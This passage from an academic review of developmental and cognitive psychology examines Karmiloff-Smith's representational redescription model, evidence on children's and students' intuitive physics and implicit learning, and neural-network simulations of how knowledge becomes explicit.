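|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Balances them | Balances them | None that is explicit |
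| Abstraction nonverbal | Balances them | Fails | None that is explicit |
| Abstraction verbal | Balances them | Fails | Weight only |
| E3 | Balances them | Balances them | Weight and distance |

Butler is right that the model does not tie phases to ages. But Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder reported the dip by age, so the newer result counts against their finding. The reply is also somewhat circular. The scheme puts children in the middle levels because they fail on uneven beams, so success is bound to dip when we plot it against level.

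The scheme does not guarantee that children pass through the levels in this order. Pine and Messer (2003) tested children on five successive days and found that they did, but some children in Butler's own study moved to a less advanced level between the first session and the last. The order is therefore at best a tendency.

The work by Pine and colleagues also changes the model. Many children could give an explanation based on weight while they were still failing to balance uneven beams, so children can put their knowledge into words before the final level. Some children at the implicit level could apparently also predict whether a beam would balance before they tried it. Knowledge that a child can use to predict as well as to act is already partly explicit.

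Teaching affects the process too. Phillips and Tolmie (2007) found that when parents explained the principle of balance to their children or described strategies, the children got better at combining performance with understanding and began to use similar explanations themselves. The model explains the change mostly through processes inside the child, but it is compatible with outside help.

Butler's teaching experiment on counting supports it better. Children who had not yet reached the implicit level gained from practice in a procedure, while those at the implicit level or above gained from teaching about the concept. We would expect this if children need a working procedure before they have anything to redescribe. To show what can happen otherwise, Karmiloff-Smith cites work by Hennessy in which children learned principles of arithmetic from a teacher and repeated them perfectly, but broke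 them when they solved problems.

### Choosing between "a" and "the"

It is easy to see that a child has mastered the blocks, but this reveals little about how the child gets from one kind of success to another. Karmiloff-Smith's study of French articles followed that change more closely. She analysed 996 remarks by children aged 4 to 12, made up of 482 corrections to their own speech and 514 comments on why they had chosen or understood a word as they did.

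In one task, a boy doll and a girl doll each had a playroom, and one might have three balls while the other had only one. The experimenter asked to borrow "the ball" from the doll with one or "a ball" from the doll with several, and the child had to work out which doll was being asked. Children who answered correctly must have used the article, whatever reason they gave. A 5-year-old who correctly chose the boy said it was "because he's got a car", although both dolls had cars. An 8-year-old pointed out that the experimenter would have used a different word when speaking to the girl.

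Some of the children's corrections to their own speech fixed a real error, as when a child of 4 said "the book" and changed it to "a book" because there were several. Others changed wording that was already acceptable. A child of 6 said "you hid a cup", then changed it to "the cup", when there was only one cup and nobody could have misunderstood. Another child, aged 7, changed "my watch" to "the watch" when no other watch was present. Karmiloff-Smith argued that children make such corrections only if they have linked the words in a system, because they are responding to what the rejected word would have implied, as "my watch" suggests that someone else's watch is there too.

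Children made these unnecessary corrections after they had learned to use the articles correctly, and well before they could give good explanations. At age 7, such corrections made up 84 percent of all corrections (about 70 of 83), but only 5 percent of the children's comments (about 5 of 97) mentioned how one article contrasts with another. That share rose to 48 percent at age 9 and 77 percent among the oldest children.

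The gap is large, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of different totals, and neither is the proportion of children who have a particular ability. Karmiloff-Smith warned against drawing conclusions from the precise figures. The questions may also have widened the gap, since a child asked "how did you know?" has good reason to talk about the toys, even if she could say something about the words. The evidence is stronger for the order than for the length of the delay, because comments that mention the system are rare until age 8 or 9.

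She took this order to mean that children don't need conscious knowledge of the article system to build it. But in a German study by Böhme, children who showed more awareness of possessives and gender at a first test did better five months later, while good performance at the first test did not predict later performance or awareness. Karmiloff-Smith replied that drawing children's attention to language may help them, but this doesn't show that they need such help when they learn by themselves. Her reply is reasonable, but it leaves conscious knowledge with more influence than her term for it, "end-product", suggests.

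People never become able to report some of what they know. In a pilot study, older children and adults who were not linguists could not explain why they would use a pronoun at one point in a story and a full noun at another. They noticed when a speaker corrected "he" to "she", but often missed corrections that only made the story more coherent. Karmiloff-Smith suggested that speakers have to make these choices so fast that conscious access would interfere. If so, an adult who cannot state a rule may know it only implicitly, or may have redescribed it before a fast process took over.

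### Drawing a man that does not exist

In a study published in 1990, Karmiloff-Smith asked children aged 4 to 6 and 8 to 10 to draw a man, a house and an animal, and then to draw ones that do not exist. The younger children changed the size or shape of a part or left a part out. The older children also moved parts around and added parts from other kinds of things, such as wings on a house. She concluded that the younger children drew by following steps in a fixed order, so they could adjust a step or stop early but could not insert anything in the middle.

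To rule out lack of imagination as a possible explanation for this result, she asked eight young children directly to draw a man with two heads. In her account, quoted by Thomas and Johnson, the first child started to draw a second head, which reminded her of T. H. Huxley's remark about an ugly fact killing a beautiful hypothesis. But the child then gave the second head its own body, arms and legs. Seven of the eight children worked this way, slowly drawing a whole man for each head and starting again when they didn't like the result. Spensley says the same seven apparently couldn't draw the figure and managed only to copy an example.

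Spensley doubted that a fixed procedure was the reason. A child could add a second head to a finished man, as children in the original study had added wings to a finished house. That study had also relied mainly on the finished pictures, which do not show the order of the steps. She therefore watched 28 children, 16 of them aged 4 to 6, as each drew a man four times. She asked for a plain man in one drawing and a man with a beard in another. During a third, she knocked a jar of pens on the floor and asked the child to help pick them up. For the fourth, she asked for a man that does not exist.

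If the children had been following a fixed procedure, they should have drawn the parts in the same order each time. Only 3 of the 28 did so for the parts common to all their drawings, and only one of these was in the younger group. Every child who was interrupted went straight back to the unfinished drawing. All but two drew the beard along with the face instead of adding it at the end. The younger children still made simpler changes than the older ones, as Karmiloff-Smith had found, but nearly all made their changes in the middle of the drawing.

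Spensley then gave 15 other children, aged 4 to 6, more specific instructions, such as to draw a man with too many of something or with legs in the wrong place. Only Michelle, aged 5, failed at any of these. She also drew two men when she tried to draw one with two heads, but she drew a head and body for each before going back to add the faces and arms, so even she was not running one complete procedure and then another.

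She also timed ten 5-year-olds as they copied pictures. They took 99.7 seconds on average to copy a man with two heads and 98.9 seconds to copy a man with a hat and bow tie. Drawing a man freehand took 65.5 seconds. Children copy slowly whatever the picture, so their slowness isn't evidence that they have to build a new procedure for the second head.

According to Spensley, Karmiloff-Smith accepted these points and came to think that drawing was an unusually difficult case, because the marks on the paper remind a child where to continue. She still held that early procedures in other domains have a fixed order. The difference between the age groups still needs an explanation. Spensley suggests that changing the shape of one part requires attention only to that part, while putting a pig's feet on a man requires thinking about how both bodies fit together. Young children may have less capacity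 for this, or plan less.

Mastery is also hard to define in drawing. A block either balances or falls, but no similar test shows when a child has learned to draw a man. Three-year-olds draw people as a head with two legs, which adults recognise at once. Many 5-year-olds still leave out the neck, and they keep borrowing improvements from one another, such as a friend's way of drawing hands. Without a clear point of success, researchers cannot test whether success came before redescription.

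### New knowledge or a new use of old knowledge

If children do become more flexible after they succeed, they might have re-encoded what they know or, as Abrahamsen argues with the example of Paloma, gained new processes for using it in its old form. Paloma first draws figures with a leg missing, and later draws them with an arm and a leg swapped. To explain the later drawings, Abrahamsen adds one more process, which rearranges Paloma's concepts of the body parts before the earlier process applies them to the old drawing routine.

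Her account has trouble explaining change that happens one domain at a time, but she points out that the domains change at more similar ages than they seem to. In several of Karmiloff-Smith's domains, the implicit level appears at age 3 or 4, the first explicit level at about 5 and the conscious levels at 6 or 7. A process might begin in one domain, spread to a few others and only then become general. However, Hollis and Low (2005) found that teaching children to draw imaginary people did not help them draw imaginary houses. This result fits a domain-by-domain account better, although one period of teaching may be too short for a process to spread.

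Spensley's results are a problem for both sides. Abrahamsen also assumes that children start with an automatic routine whose parts they can't access, but the children in Spensley's study could access the parts at age 4 or 5. Spensley still thinks that new representations explain flexibility, but she thinks children build them by representing their own behaviour and surroundings afresh, without any hidden process that operates on stored procedures.

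Carassa and Tirassa object that the model describes how people use their knowledge, not how they encode it. The house-building children show this most clearly. The same child balances a block in one task and fails to balance it in another. Her goal changes between the tasks, and it is implausible that she re-encodes her knowledge between them. Karmiloff-Smith can answer that the child holds two representations and her goal determines which one she uses, but a single representation used in two ways would produce the same behaviour.

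A child's behaviour depends on both a representation and the process that uses it, and a change in either can produce the same new behaviour. Timing might help a little in telling the two apart. If a child has to run through the whole routine each time she wants one part of it, she probably has no separate copy of that part. If she gets to the part quickly, she may have made a copy, or practice may have made her search faster. Campbell and Freeman complained in 1994 that Karmiloff-Smith had not specified clearly enough what a representation is, which makes it even harder to say what would count as evidence of a new one.

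Abrahamsen thought that choosing between the two accounts would require working versions of both, which researchers could compare with what children do. Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up the particular phases and levels she had proposed in 1986. Thomas and Johnson recount that she became more interested in computational models that take account of how the brain works.

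## Studies of students and adults: coherent answers and missing reports

A child who insists that blocks balance at the middle is making one general claim about the physical world. Older students have many ideas about how things move, and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether these ideas form a theory.

### Impetus or knowledge in pieces

After a ball thrown straight up leaves the hand, gravity is the only force on it, if we ignore the air. In a chapter on conceptual change research, the education researcher Andrea diSessa explains that gravity slows the ball until it stops at the top, then speeds it up on the way down. Beginners usually add an upward force, which they think the hand has put into the ball. *The Changing Meanings of Force* (Ioannides and Vosniadou, 2002) describes a test in which 34 first-year engineering students drew the forces on a tossed coin. Only 12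 percent got it right, and 90 percent of the others drew an upward force as well as gravity. In two other groups, tested at the end of a mechanics course, 28 and 30 percent got it right.

Michael McCloskey proposed in 1983 that such answers come from an intuitive theory with two main claims. The first is that setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving. The second is that the object slows down and stops because its impetus gradually runs out. The medieval philosopher Jean Buridan held much the same view.

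diSessa's rival account, "knowledge in pieces", holds that people have hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas drawn from everyday experience, such as that more effort brings more result. Certain situations bring each idea to mind as a whole, and people cannot explain it any further. On this view, McCloskey's theory is really about half a dozen of these ideas, which work together in some situations and come apart in others.

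Michael Ranney compared predictions about a weight released from a swinging pendulum with predictions about a trapeze artist letting go in mid-swing. Someone applying a theory of impetus should make the same prediction for both, but only 20 percent of people did. Even when people called the two situations fundamentally similar, only 31 percent of their drawings matched. When Anderson and colleagues varied features such as mass and speed, students' predictions changed with the context, but their explanations were fairly consistent. A researcher who relied on explanations would therefore see more evidence that students hold a theory than one who relied on predictions.

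### Who counts as consistent

Ioannides and Vosniadou interviewed 105 pupils aged 4 to 16 at a school in Thessaloniki. They showed each child drawings of stones and balloons that were lying still, standing on a hill, falling or flying through the air. In some drawings, a man was pushing the object. They asked 27 questions about whether there was a force on these objects and why. If the children relied on a theory, their answers should form a consistent pattern.

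The researchers expected children to think of force in one of four ways: as something inside big or heavy objects, as something objects acquire when they move, as a push or pull, or as gravity. At most 30 of the 105 children fitted one of these patterns. Many others seemed to combine ideas, for example by saying that a heavy stone has force when it lies still and gains more when someone throws it. Ioannides and Vosniadou added such combinations, which gave them seven meanings of force. They counted children as consistent if they used each part of a combination in its own kind of situation. By this rule, 93 children were consistent.

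The combinations made it easier for children to count as consistent. Children who combined internal and acquired force could say that a stone on a pointed hilltop had either more or less force than a stable one. Ioannides and Vosniadou argue that this combination contradicts itself, because a stone with an internal force should have resisted whoever set it moving, but they still counted the 24 children who used it as consistent.

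diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, repeated the interview in English with 30 children, from preschool to high school. They used ten sets of questions, each about two situations and how the forces in them compared. They then counted the sets on which a child's answers did not fit a given meaning. They did not score explanations, which should have made it easier for a child to fit.

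| Study | Rule for counting a child as consistent | Consistent children |
|---|---|---|
| Ioannides and Vosniadou | Fits one of the four expected meanings | At most 30 of 105 (29%) |
| Ioannides and Vosniadou | Fits one of seven meanings, including combinations | 93 of 105 (89%) |
| diSessa and colleagues | Fits one of the seven meanings on all ten sets | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| diSessa and colleagues | Fits on at least eight of ten sets, leaving out preschoolers | 10 of 21 (48%) |

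A strict rule penalises careless answers as well as inconsistent ideas. Four of the 21 older children changed their answer when the interviewer later repeated an identical question, which is roughly what we would expect if one answer in ten were a slip. Each set required three answers, so if slips were independent, a child with a perfectly consistent idea would fit on all ten sets only about 4 percent of the time, and on at least eight sets about 46 percent of the time. This is close to the 48 percent that diSessa and colleagues found, so the repeated interview alone is weak evidence that children's ideas are fragmented. But slips at that rate should also have spoiled the Greek result, so either the Greek children answered much more consistently or the scoring was more lenient.

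diSessa and colleagues also checked whether the children shared some meanings that nobody had thought of. They compared every child's answers with every other child's and found 11 matches. If 27 of the 30 children had shared seven meanings, there would have been at least 39, while random answers would almost never have produced even one. The researchers estimated that the answers were more consistent with 15 to 20 patterns, although slips would have reduced the number of matches too.

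Their additional questions are better evidence because they introduced situations in which the seven meanings would not predict a difference. They asked about a ball moving in a circle, either whirling on a string or running inside a tube. The motion is the same and a physicist would consider the situations equivalent, but 12 of 18 children said the forces were different. Most of those who compared the sizes of the forces thought the string exerted more. The team also asked eight of the children who had seemed to share the meaning based on gravity about a large and a small block leaning on each other, and they gave seven different patterns of answers.

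A child who thinks that strings pull and tubes only guide may have a more detailed theory than the researchers credited her with. diSessa and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Physicists group situations by their own principles, so students' ideas will look fragmented to a researcher who groups situations the same way. A beginner may apply a single idea of balance to both scales and a person's karma, which physicists would not group together.

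The difference between the studies may also be partly due to language. The Greek word for force, *dynamis*, also means strength and power, so a child could sensibly say that a heavy stone lying still has it. *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence* (Clark, 2014) reports that earlier studies found differences between every city and country compared. A new comparison of two Turkish cities found no difference between them, though students differed by grade and academic major.

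These interviews measure how consistently children apply the word "force" to a certain range of cases, and how coherent the children look depends on which cases the interviewer includes. diSessa and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell almost nothing from their data about how a student's ideas are connected. To test for connections, a researcher could convince a student that a thrown ball contains no impetus and see whether the student also changes her mind about why a rolling ball stops.

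### A grammar that people use but cannot state

diSessa and colleagues left out the children's explanations because they were often too vague to score. In research on artificial grammars, the poor explanations are what interest psychologists. Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" in 1967 for what happens when people pick up something about the structure of letter strings without being able to describe it. The strings come from a set of rules like these:

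| Position in the grammar | What can come next |
|---|---|
| State 1 (start) | M, then go to state 2; or V, then go to state 3 |
| State 2 | T, and stay in state 2; or X, then go to state 3 |
| State 3 | R, and stay in state 3; or S, and stop |

This grammar allows MTTXS and VRRS but not VTXS, because after V the string is in state 3, where T cannot occur. In a typical experiment, participants memorise a list of legal strings without knowing that the strings follow rules. The experimenter then tells them that rules exist and asks them to sort new strings, half of which are legal. Guessing would give 50 percent correct, and people usually get about 60 to 70 percent. Someone who gets 65 out of 100 right is three standard deviations above chance, yet few participants can state any of the rules, and some say they are guessing.

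Reber thought that people had unconsciously learned abstract rules, much as they learn the grammar of their own language, but they may have learned something simpler. Only ten pairs of letters can occur in the small grammar above, such as MT and XR. Anyone who knew those pairs, and knew that strings begin with M or V and end with S, could sort every string correctly without knowing about the three states. Reber's grammars used the same letter in several places, so knowing the pairs would not be enough to sort every string, but it could still raise a score well above 50 percent. A participant who knew only pairs would be unable to state the rules if the experimenter asked, because she had not learned them.

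In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) generalised this objection. Under their information criterion, a test must measure awareness of the information that actually improved performance. They reviewed several kinds of experiment and concluded that none had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. In their view, people often can't report the rules of a grammar because they have learned whole strings or fragments. Such knowledge would be closer to Lena's memorised list than to Carol's separate words. They did find good evidence that learning rules and memorising instances are different processes, but both can be conscious.

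Their main example is a study by Lewicki and colleagues (1987), in which a target appeared in one of four quarters of a screen on each of seven consecutive trials. Its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined its position on trial 7. People got faster at finding it on trial 7, and slowed down when the researchers moved it to the diagonally opposite quarter. None of them could report a rule, but the researchers accepted only a full account of the four earlier positions and the final one. The position on trial 6 alone helped predict the position on trial 7. If the target was in quarter A on trial 6, it had a two-thirds chance of being in A or D on trial 7. A person who had noticed this could respond faster and explain why, and the researchers would still have classified her as unaware.

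### When a failed report counts

Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion requires a test of awareness to be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. They suggest making the awareness test and the performance test as similar as possible, changing only the instructions. In Lewicki's experiment, people responded to targets on a screen with the keys under their fingers and the previous trial fresh in memory. Most of those cues were gone when they later had to describe the rules. The typing study partly met the criterion by including a recognition test.

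Asking people during learning would avoid forgetting, but the question may draw their attention to the pattern. In a conditioning study by Baeyens and colleagues, people seemed aware of 18 percent of the relationships between stimuli when they answered only afterwards. When they also gave ratings during learning, this rose to 77 percent.

A similar test also has a drawback, because participants who look at pairs of letters and pick out the legal ones may rely on a feeling of familiarity that comes from implicit knowledge. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is explicit, just as a poor answer to an open question doesn't prove that it is implicit.

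One way around these difficulties is to look for a condition that affects the two supposed kinds of learning in opposite ways. Hayes and Broadbent (1988) asked people to make a computer-simulated person friendly. The simulated person's attitude depended on the participant's latest entry in one group and on the entry before that in the other, a rule people found much harder to explain. When the rule changed, the group with the easier rule suffered more than the other group if participants also had to generate random letters or digits, and less if they did not. This looked like good evidence for two separate systems, but Green and Shanks (1993) could not replicate either result.

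Most experiments still depend on finding no awareness, and small samples often miss awareness that is there. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2016) reviewed 73 studies of contextual cueing, in which people find a target faster when it appears in a layout they have seen before, and then try to recognise the repeated layouts. Most of the individual awareness tests found no significant recognition, but together they showed recognition about 0.31 standard deviations above chance. A study with 20 participants would miss an effect of that size about three times in four, and detecting it four times in five would take more than 80 participants.

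The handbook chapter *Implicit learning* also lists unreliable measures among the problems for such research. If an awareness test has few questions, some people who know the answers will score at chance by bad luck. A researcher who classes the low scorers as "unaware" will include these people, and their good performance will look like unconscious learning. Vadillo and colleagues (2022), in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes*, pointed out that performance and awareness scores can be almost uncorrelated even if both depend on exactly the same knowledge, because each score is so noisy.

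Paul Reber (2013) traces much of the controversy to defining implicit memory by a lack of awareness, which nobody can prove. Larger samples can limit how much awareness a test might have missed, but they can't rule it out. So people who can't report what they learned may still have explicit knowledge of it, especially if researchers asked them for rules they didn't need.

### Which part of the knowledge is explicit

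A participant can also know that a string is legal without knowing that she knows it. Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner's *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (1999) distinguishes these possibilities by which parts of the knowledge the person represents. When she sees VRRS, she may represent only a property, such as being legal, without attributing it to the string that triggered the representation. She may also represent the fact that VRRS is legal. If she represents that fact, she may also represent her own attitude to it, which is that she knows it and isn't guessing.

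Experimenters can test whether the attitude is explicit by asking participants how confident they are. If a participant says she guessed on 50 strings but gets 33 of them right, she probably has some knowledge that she does not recognise as knowledge. Being no more accurate when she feels sure than when she feels unsure is also evidence of such knowledge. She doesn't have to describe a grammar for these tests, but the results depend on what she means by "guess", since a cautious person may use the word whenever she is less than fairly confident.

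The analysis also distinguishes between different pieces of knowledge. Someone may be certain, and right, that VRRS is legal without knowing what makes it legal. Her knowledge that the string is legal is then fully explicit, but the knowledge of letter pairs that produced it may not be. In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, Dienes and Perner connect fully explicit knowledge with consciousness, using the theory that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in it. By that standard, other mental processes could use a fact before the person is conscious of knowing it, much as Karmiloff-Smith proposed for her first explicit level.

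Jiménez and Cleeremans (1999) object that this leaves implicit knowledge with no apparent effects, because Dienes and Perner attribute every effect an experiment reveals to a representation just explicit enough to cause it. Dienes and Perner reply that their analysis implies the opposite. They can point out that a state may affect behaviour through its explicit part while the rest stays implicit. For example, a person's feeling that a string is legal may lead her to the right answer even though she believes she is guessing.

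## Computer simulations of redescription

Psychologists have to infer the form of a person's knowledge from what the person does and says, but the builder of a simulation chooses the form and can then test whether re-encoding the knowledge has the effects Karmiloff-Smith described. In *The Cognizer's Innards*, Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993) argued that learning in the neural networks of their time stopped at the point where redescription begins in children.

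### What the balance-scale network lacked

One of their examples was the balance-scale network that McClelland presented at a conference in Oxford in 1987. As he trained it on balance problems, its answers changed in the same order as children's do. Children first go by the number of weights and only later consider distance. With three weights at distance 2 on the left and two weights at distance 4 on the right, a child who counts weights says the left side will go down. The right side actually goes down, because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2.

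Karmiloff-Smith was in the audience. She told McClelland afterwards that he had dealt with implicit knowledge but not with redescription, which mattered more to her.

Suppose someone asks where a load of 3 must hang to balance a load of 2 at distance 3. A person who knows the rule multiplies 2 by 3, divides the result by 3, and answers 2. No one can ask the network this question directly, because it takes loads and distances as input and outputs which side will go down. An experimenter could still find the answer by entering one distance after another until the network predicted that neither side would go down. After redescription, another process could use what the network had learned about distance without this trial and error.

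### Pruning a trained network or adding to it

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith wanted the re-encoded version to be leaner and less spread out than the original network, so that other processes could operate on its parts. Abrahamsen discusses two methods they considered. One was cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity and might supply explicit categories. She recommends caution, because different clustering methods group the same items differently, and two fairly similar items can end up in separate main groups.

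The other method builds on skeletonization, a technique that Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky published in 1989 for removing the units that a trained network needs least. They defined the relevance of unit *i* as the difference it makes to the network's error *E*:

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

A unit with relevance near zero can be removed because the network does about as well without it. Calculating relevance exactly would require running the examples again for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated it from how the error changes as a unit's influence weakens slightly.

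Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed pruning a copy of the network and keeping the original. The original would still do the task well. The pruned copy would fit the training examples less closely, but it might generalise further or give the learner a head start in a related domain. Abrahamsen thought this was potentially the most important suggestion in their paper, though they had not built a working model of it. She had considered copying whole networks herself, but couldn't think of any pair of domains where a copy would offer an obvious advantage. A more basic problem is that a pruned network's knowledge is still available only when an input runs through it. Pruning might make it easier for another process to work out what each remaining unit does, but it does not supply that process.

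In *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, Brook (1998) concentrated on a method that adds units to a network during training. A cascade-correlation network starts with no units between its input and its output. When training stops reducing the error, the program adds a unit whose activation correlates as strongly as possible with the remaining error, then freezes the weights coming into it. Each new unit also receives the activations of the units added earlier, so it can combine what they detect. Because the frozen weights don't change, early representations survive alongside later ones, as Karmiloff-Smith said they do in children.

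Brook trained such networks to count short series of stimuli and to compare their numbers, and found that learning one task sometimes helped with another. But a further study, with networks that learned formal grammars, suggested that this help depended on how similar the stimuli looked. If we replaced every letter in the grammar that produces MTTXS and VRRS with a different letter, a learner with an explicit representation of the grammar's three states would only have to learn the new letters. A network that benefits from earlier training only when the letters stay the same hasn't separated the structure from the letters.

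The timing doesn't fit well either. Cascade-correlation adds a unit because the network is still making errors, and stops when the error is small enough. Karmiloff-Smith thought redescription starts at about that point.

### A second network that bets on the first

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, connected a second network to one that was learning to recognise digits. In one simulation, the digit network had 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units. The second network received only the activations of the 5 hidden units and had to reproduce the activations of all 35 units. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second network had reduced its error by a larger proportion than the digit network had. So the hidden units already carried a good deal of information about the digit network's overall state while that network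 was still making many mistakes.

In another simulation, the observing network had to bet on the digit network's answers, high if the answer was right and low if it was wrong. Early in training it mostly bet low, which worked because the digit network got most digits wrong. Later it mostly bet high. In between, around the 40th pass, the digit network was right about half the time and the bets were no better than chance.

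That low point suggests that the betting network had learned less than it seems. A network that only followed the overall success rate, and switched from always betting low to always betting high halfway through, would also drop to 50 percent and then recover. If the betting network could distinguish good internal states from bad ones at the halfway point, it should have beaten chance there. It may have learned to distinguish them later, but its score would have risen anyway as the digit network improved.

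Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) reported figures in *Know thyself* that can be used to check this. They simulated a patient, GY, who can make some visual discriminations without being aware of seeing anything. They trained 15 networks to recognise the position of a stimulus and to bet on their own answers, then tested them on the same patterns with and without extra noise. The bottom two rows of the table follow from the breakdown they give.

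| Result in Pasquali and colleagues' simulation | Without extra noise | With extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80% | 78.5% |
| Good bets (high when right, low when wrong) | 66% | 48.5% |
| High bets after a correct answer | 63% | 37% |
| High bets after a wrong answer | 23% | 9% |

Pasquali and colleagues concluded that with extra noise the networks were betting at chance, as GY did when he performed well without awareness. But these networks still bet high about four times as often after correct answers as after wrong ones. Their bets were nearly as informative with the noise (d′ of about 1.0) as without it (about 1.1), where d′ is the usual measure of how well such responses separate two kinds of case, here correct and wrong answers. The noise had mainly made the networks more cautious. Experiments on implicit learning face the same problem, because a person who says she is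 guessing may only be cautious.

Their simulation of grammar learning came closer to redescription. They first trained the betting network on random patterns. Then they reset the lower network and trained it on letter strings, leaving the betting network's weights unchanged, so the betting skill could not depend on the particular strings. After brief training, the lower network classified 71.8 percent of strings correctly, but only 56 percent of the bets were good.

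The betting network can use another network's states for a different task, which is a kind of access. It uses them to estimate how likely the other network's answer is to be correct. It doesn't acquire that network's knowledge of letters or digits, so it could not apply that knowledge to a new problem. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the attitude becomes more explicit while most of the content remains as implicit as before.

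### Writing rules from a skill

Ron Sun's CLARION, a computer model of skill learning, turns what it has learned into another format. Its lower level is a neural network that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. Its upper level holds explicit rules. When an action that the network rates highly succeeds, the program writes a rule linking the situation to the action. It broadens the rule to cover more situations if the rule keeps working and narrows it if the rule fails. Both levels influence what the system does next. In simulations of steering a vessel through a minefield, Sun and his colleagues found that the system learned faster with both levels than with the network alone.

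In CLARION, as in Karmiloff-Smith's account, success triggers the re-encoding and the original skill stays in use. But the program derives its rules from the network's actions and their results, without analyzing its weights. Sun also supplied the terms that rules can use to describe a situation, such as the distance to an obstacle. A child would have to find suitable terms herself, and this may be the harder part of redescription.

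### Turning one task into another

Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a system that represents a whole task as a pattern of activation, a list of numbers called *z*. One part of the system produces *z* from examples of the task, such as poker hands with the right bets. Another part uses *z* to set the weights of the network that plays, so changing *z* changes how the system plays.

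This makes it possible to turn a way of winning into a way of losing. Suppose the system has learned to win and to lose at hearts, rummy and blackjack. It takes the winning and losing patterns for hearts and rummy as examples and works out a transformation *M* from them. Training then applies *M* to the pattern for winning at blackjack and reduces the distance between the result and the pattern for losing at blackjack:

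‖M(z_win) − z_lose‖²

On the next training step, the system might use hearts and blackjack as the examples and rummy as the test. After training, it applies *M* to its pattern for winning at poker and uses the result to try to lose at poker, which it has never done before. The same network plays the games and carries out *M*, with different weights for each.

Lampinen and McClelland proved that the simpler method of adding the same list of numbers to every winning pattern is inadequate. For example, swapping two variables in a formula twice restores the original formula, which adding the same non-zero list twice can never do.

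Researchers tested the system on formulas, card games, pictures and tasks it learned through rewards. It often reached 80 to 90 percent performance on a new task without seeing any examples of it, even when the task contradicted what it had learned before. With the formulas, they trained it on 20 transformations and held out another 16, and it could also work out transformations it had not seen. The transformed pattern was also a good starting point for further learning.

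This is much better evidence of flexible use than bets on digits. However, the order is the reverse of the one Karmiloff-Smith describes. In her account, children first have a working procedure and later re-encode it, while this system first forms the pattern and then derives the playing network's weights from it. The simulation shows what a system can do once its knowledge is in a form it can transform. It is less informative about how a learner whose knowledge exists only within a procedure could get it into that form.

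### Another explanation of the U-shaped curve

A simulation can also use a different mechanism to produce the behaviour that suggested redescription. In Karmiloff-Smith's playroom task with the two dolls, children did almost perfectly with *la* ("the") at every age. With *une* ("a" or "one"), 3-year-olds did well, but children of about 5 often chose the doll that had exactly one of the objects, and older children did well again. Karmiloff-Smith attributed the errors to the link that redescription creates between the word's two meanings.

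Zondervan and Taatgen's *The Determiners Model* reproduced this curve with ACT-R, a general computer model of thinking. In ACT-R, rules compete, and the system favours those that give good results for little effort. At age 3, the simulated child can't use a number word to express an amount. She usually takes *une* to introduce one of several objects, and so chooses the right doll about 90 percent of the time. When she learns to count, a rule that *une* means exactly one starts to compete with this reading.

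That rule prevails because its mistakes matter less. A child who takes "give me a plate" to mean exactly one plate will still hand over a plate. But if someone complains of having one shoe and she hears only that he has a shoe, she won't understand that the other is missing. In the playroom, the same rule leads her to the wrong doll. She stops making this mistake when she begins to consider what the conversation was already about, because she can then work out when *une* means "a" and when it means "one".

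Zondervan and Taatgen present their simulation as an implementation of redescription, and they place the competing rules at the first explicit level. But the dip comes from the unequal consequences of two mistakes and from a skill learned elsewhere. The child doesn't have to compare her two old habits or notice that they share a word, so the simulation serves equally well as a rival to redescription. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. If this imbalance causes the dip, children should make fewer of these errors where taking "a" for "one" has worse consequences.

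The simulation does not include the other tasks in which a child would learn to count or follow a conversation, so the timing of the curve depends partly on when that knowledge is supplied from outside. Zondervan and Taatgen also acknowledge that they had no way in ACT-R to turn the final rules into facts that the child could state.

### Whether language comes first

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that language grows out of the capacity to redescribe. Dennett quotes their view that theories which trace what is distinctive about human thinking to public language have the order backwards. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also suggested that the capacity to redescribe may separate us and some other mammals from hamsters, sea slugs and ordinary neural networks.

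Dennett suspects that redescription depends on language. He begins his reply by pointing out that people can't store all their experience, so they have to keep an edited version. If they had to understand an experience well to edit it, they would have little need to think about it later. Some early part of the process must therefore work without understanding, as a high-speed camera does when it records an event for scientists to study later. Dennett thinks words first play this role when a child repeats a warning she hardly understands.

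A label has to be easy to recognise and hard to confuse. Dennett imagines someone searching thousands of shoeboxes for a key. Putting a check mark on each box she has searched would save her from looking in it twice, but a faint smudge would not, because some boxes may already have smudges. Words make good labels because their sounds are arbitrary and distinctive. A child can later drop the sounds and invent private labels for features of her own activities. Dennett suspects that even a process for pruning copies of networks would have developed from skills first used for language.

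The simulations count against a strong version of this view. A betting network reads another network's states without words, and Lampinen and McClelland's system can learn from examples alone to switch from winning to losing. But someone had already sorted those examples into winning and losing versions of the same games, which gave the system some of the help that a child gets from the words "win" and "lose". Dennett also concedes that a child need not use words every time she redescribes something. His claim is about how she first gets the ability, which none of these simulations tests.

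Animals might provide a better test. Dennett asks whether any animals make marks to simplify their own tasks, apart from scent trails and territorial marks, which are mainly for other animals. Birds that store seeds may use the debris at an emptied store as a sign not to search there again. Dennett is tempted to count this as marking, but the birds would leave the debris anyway.

### Who starts the re-encoding

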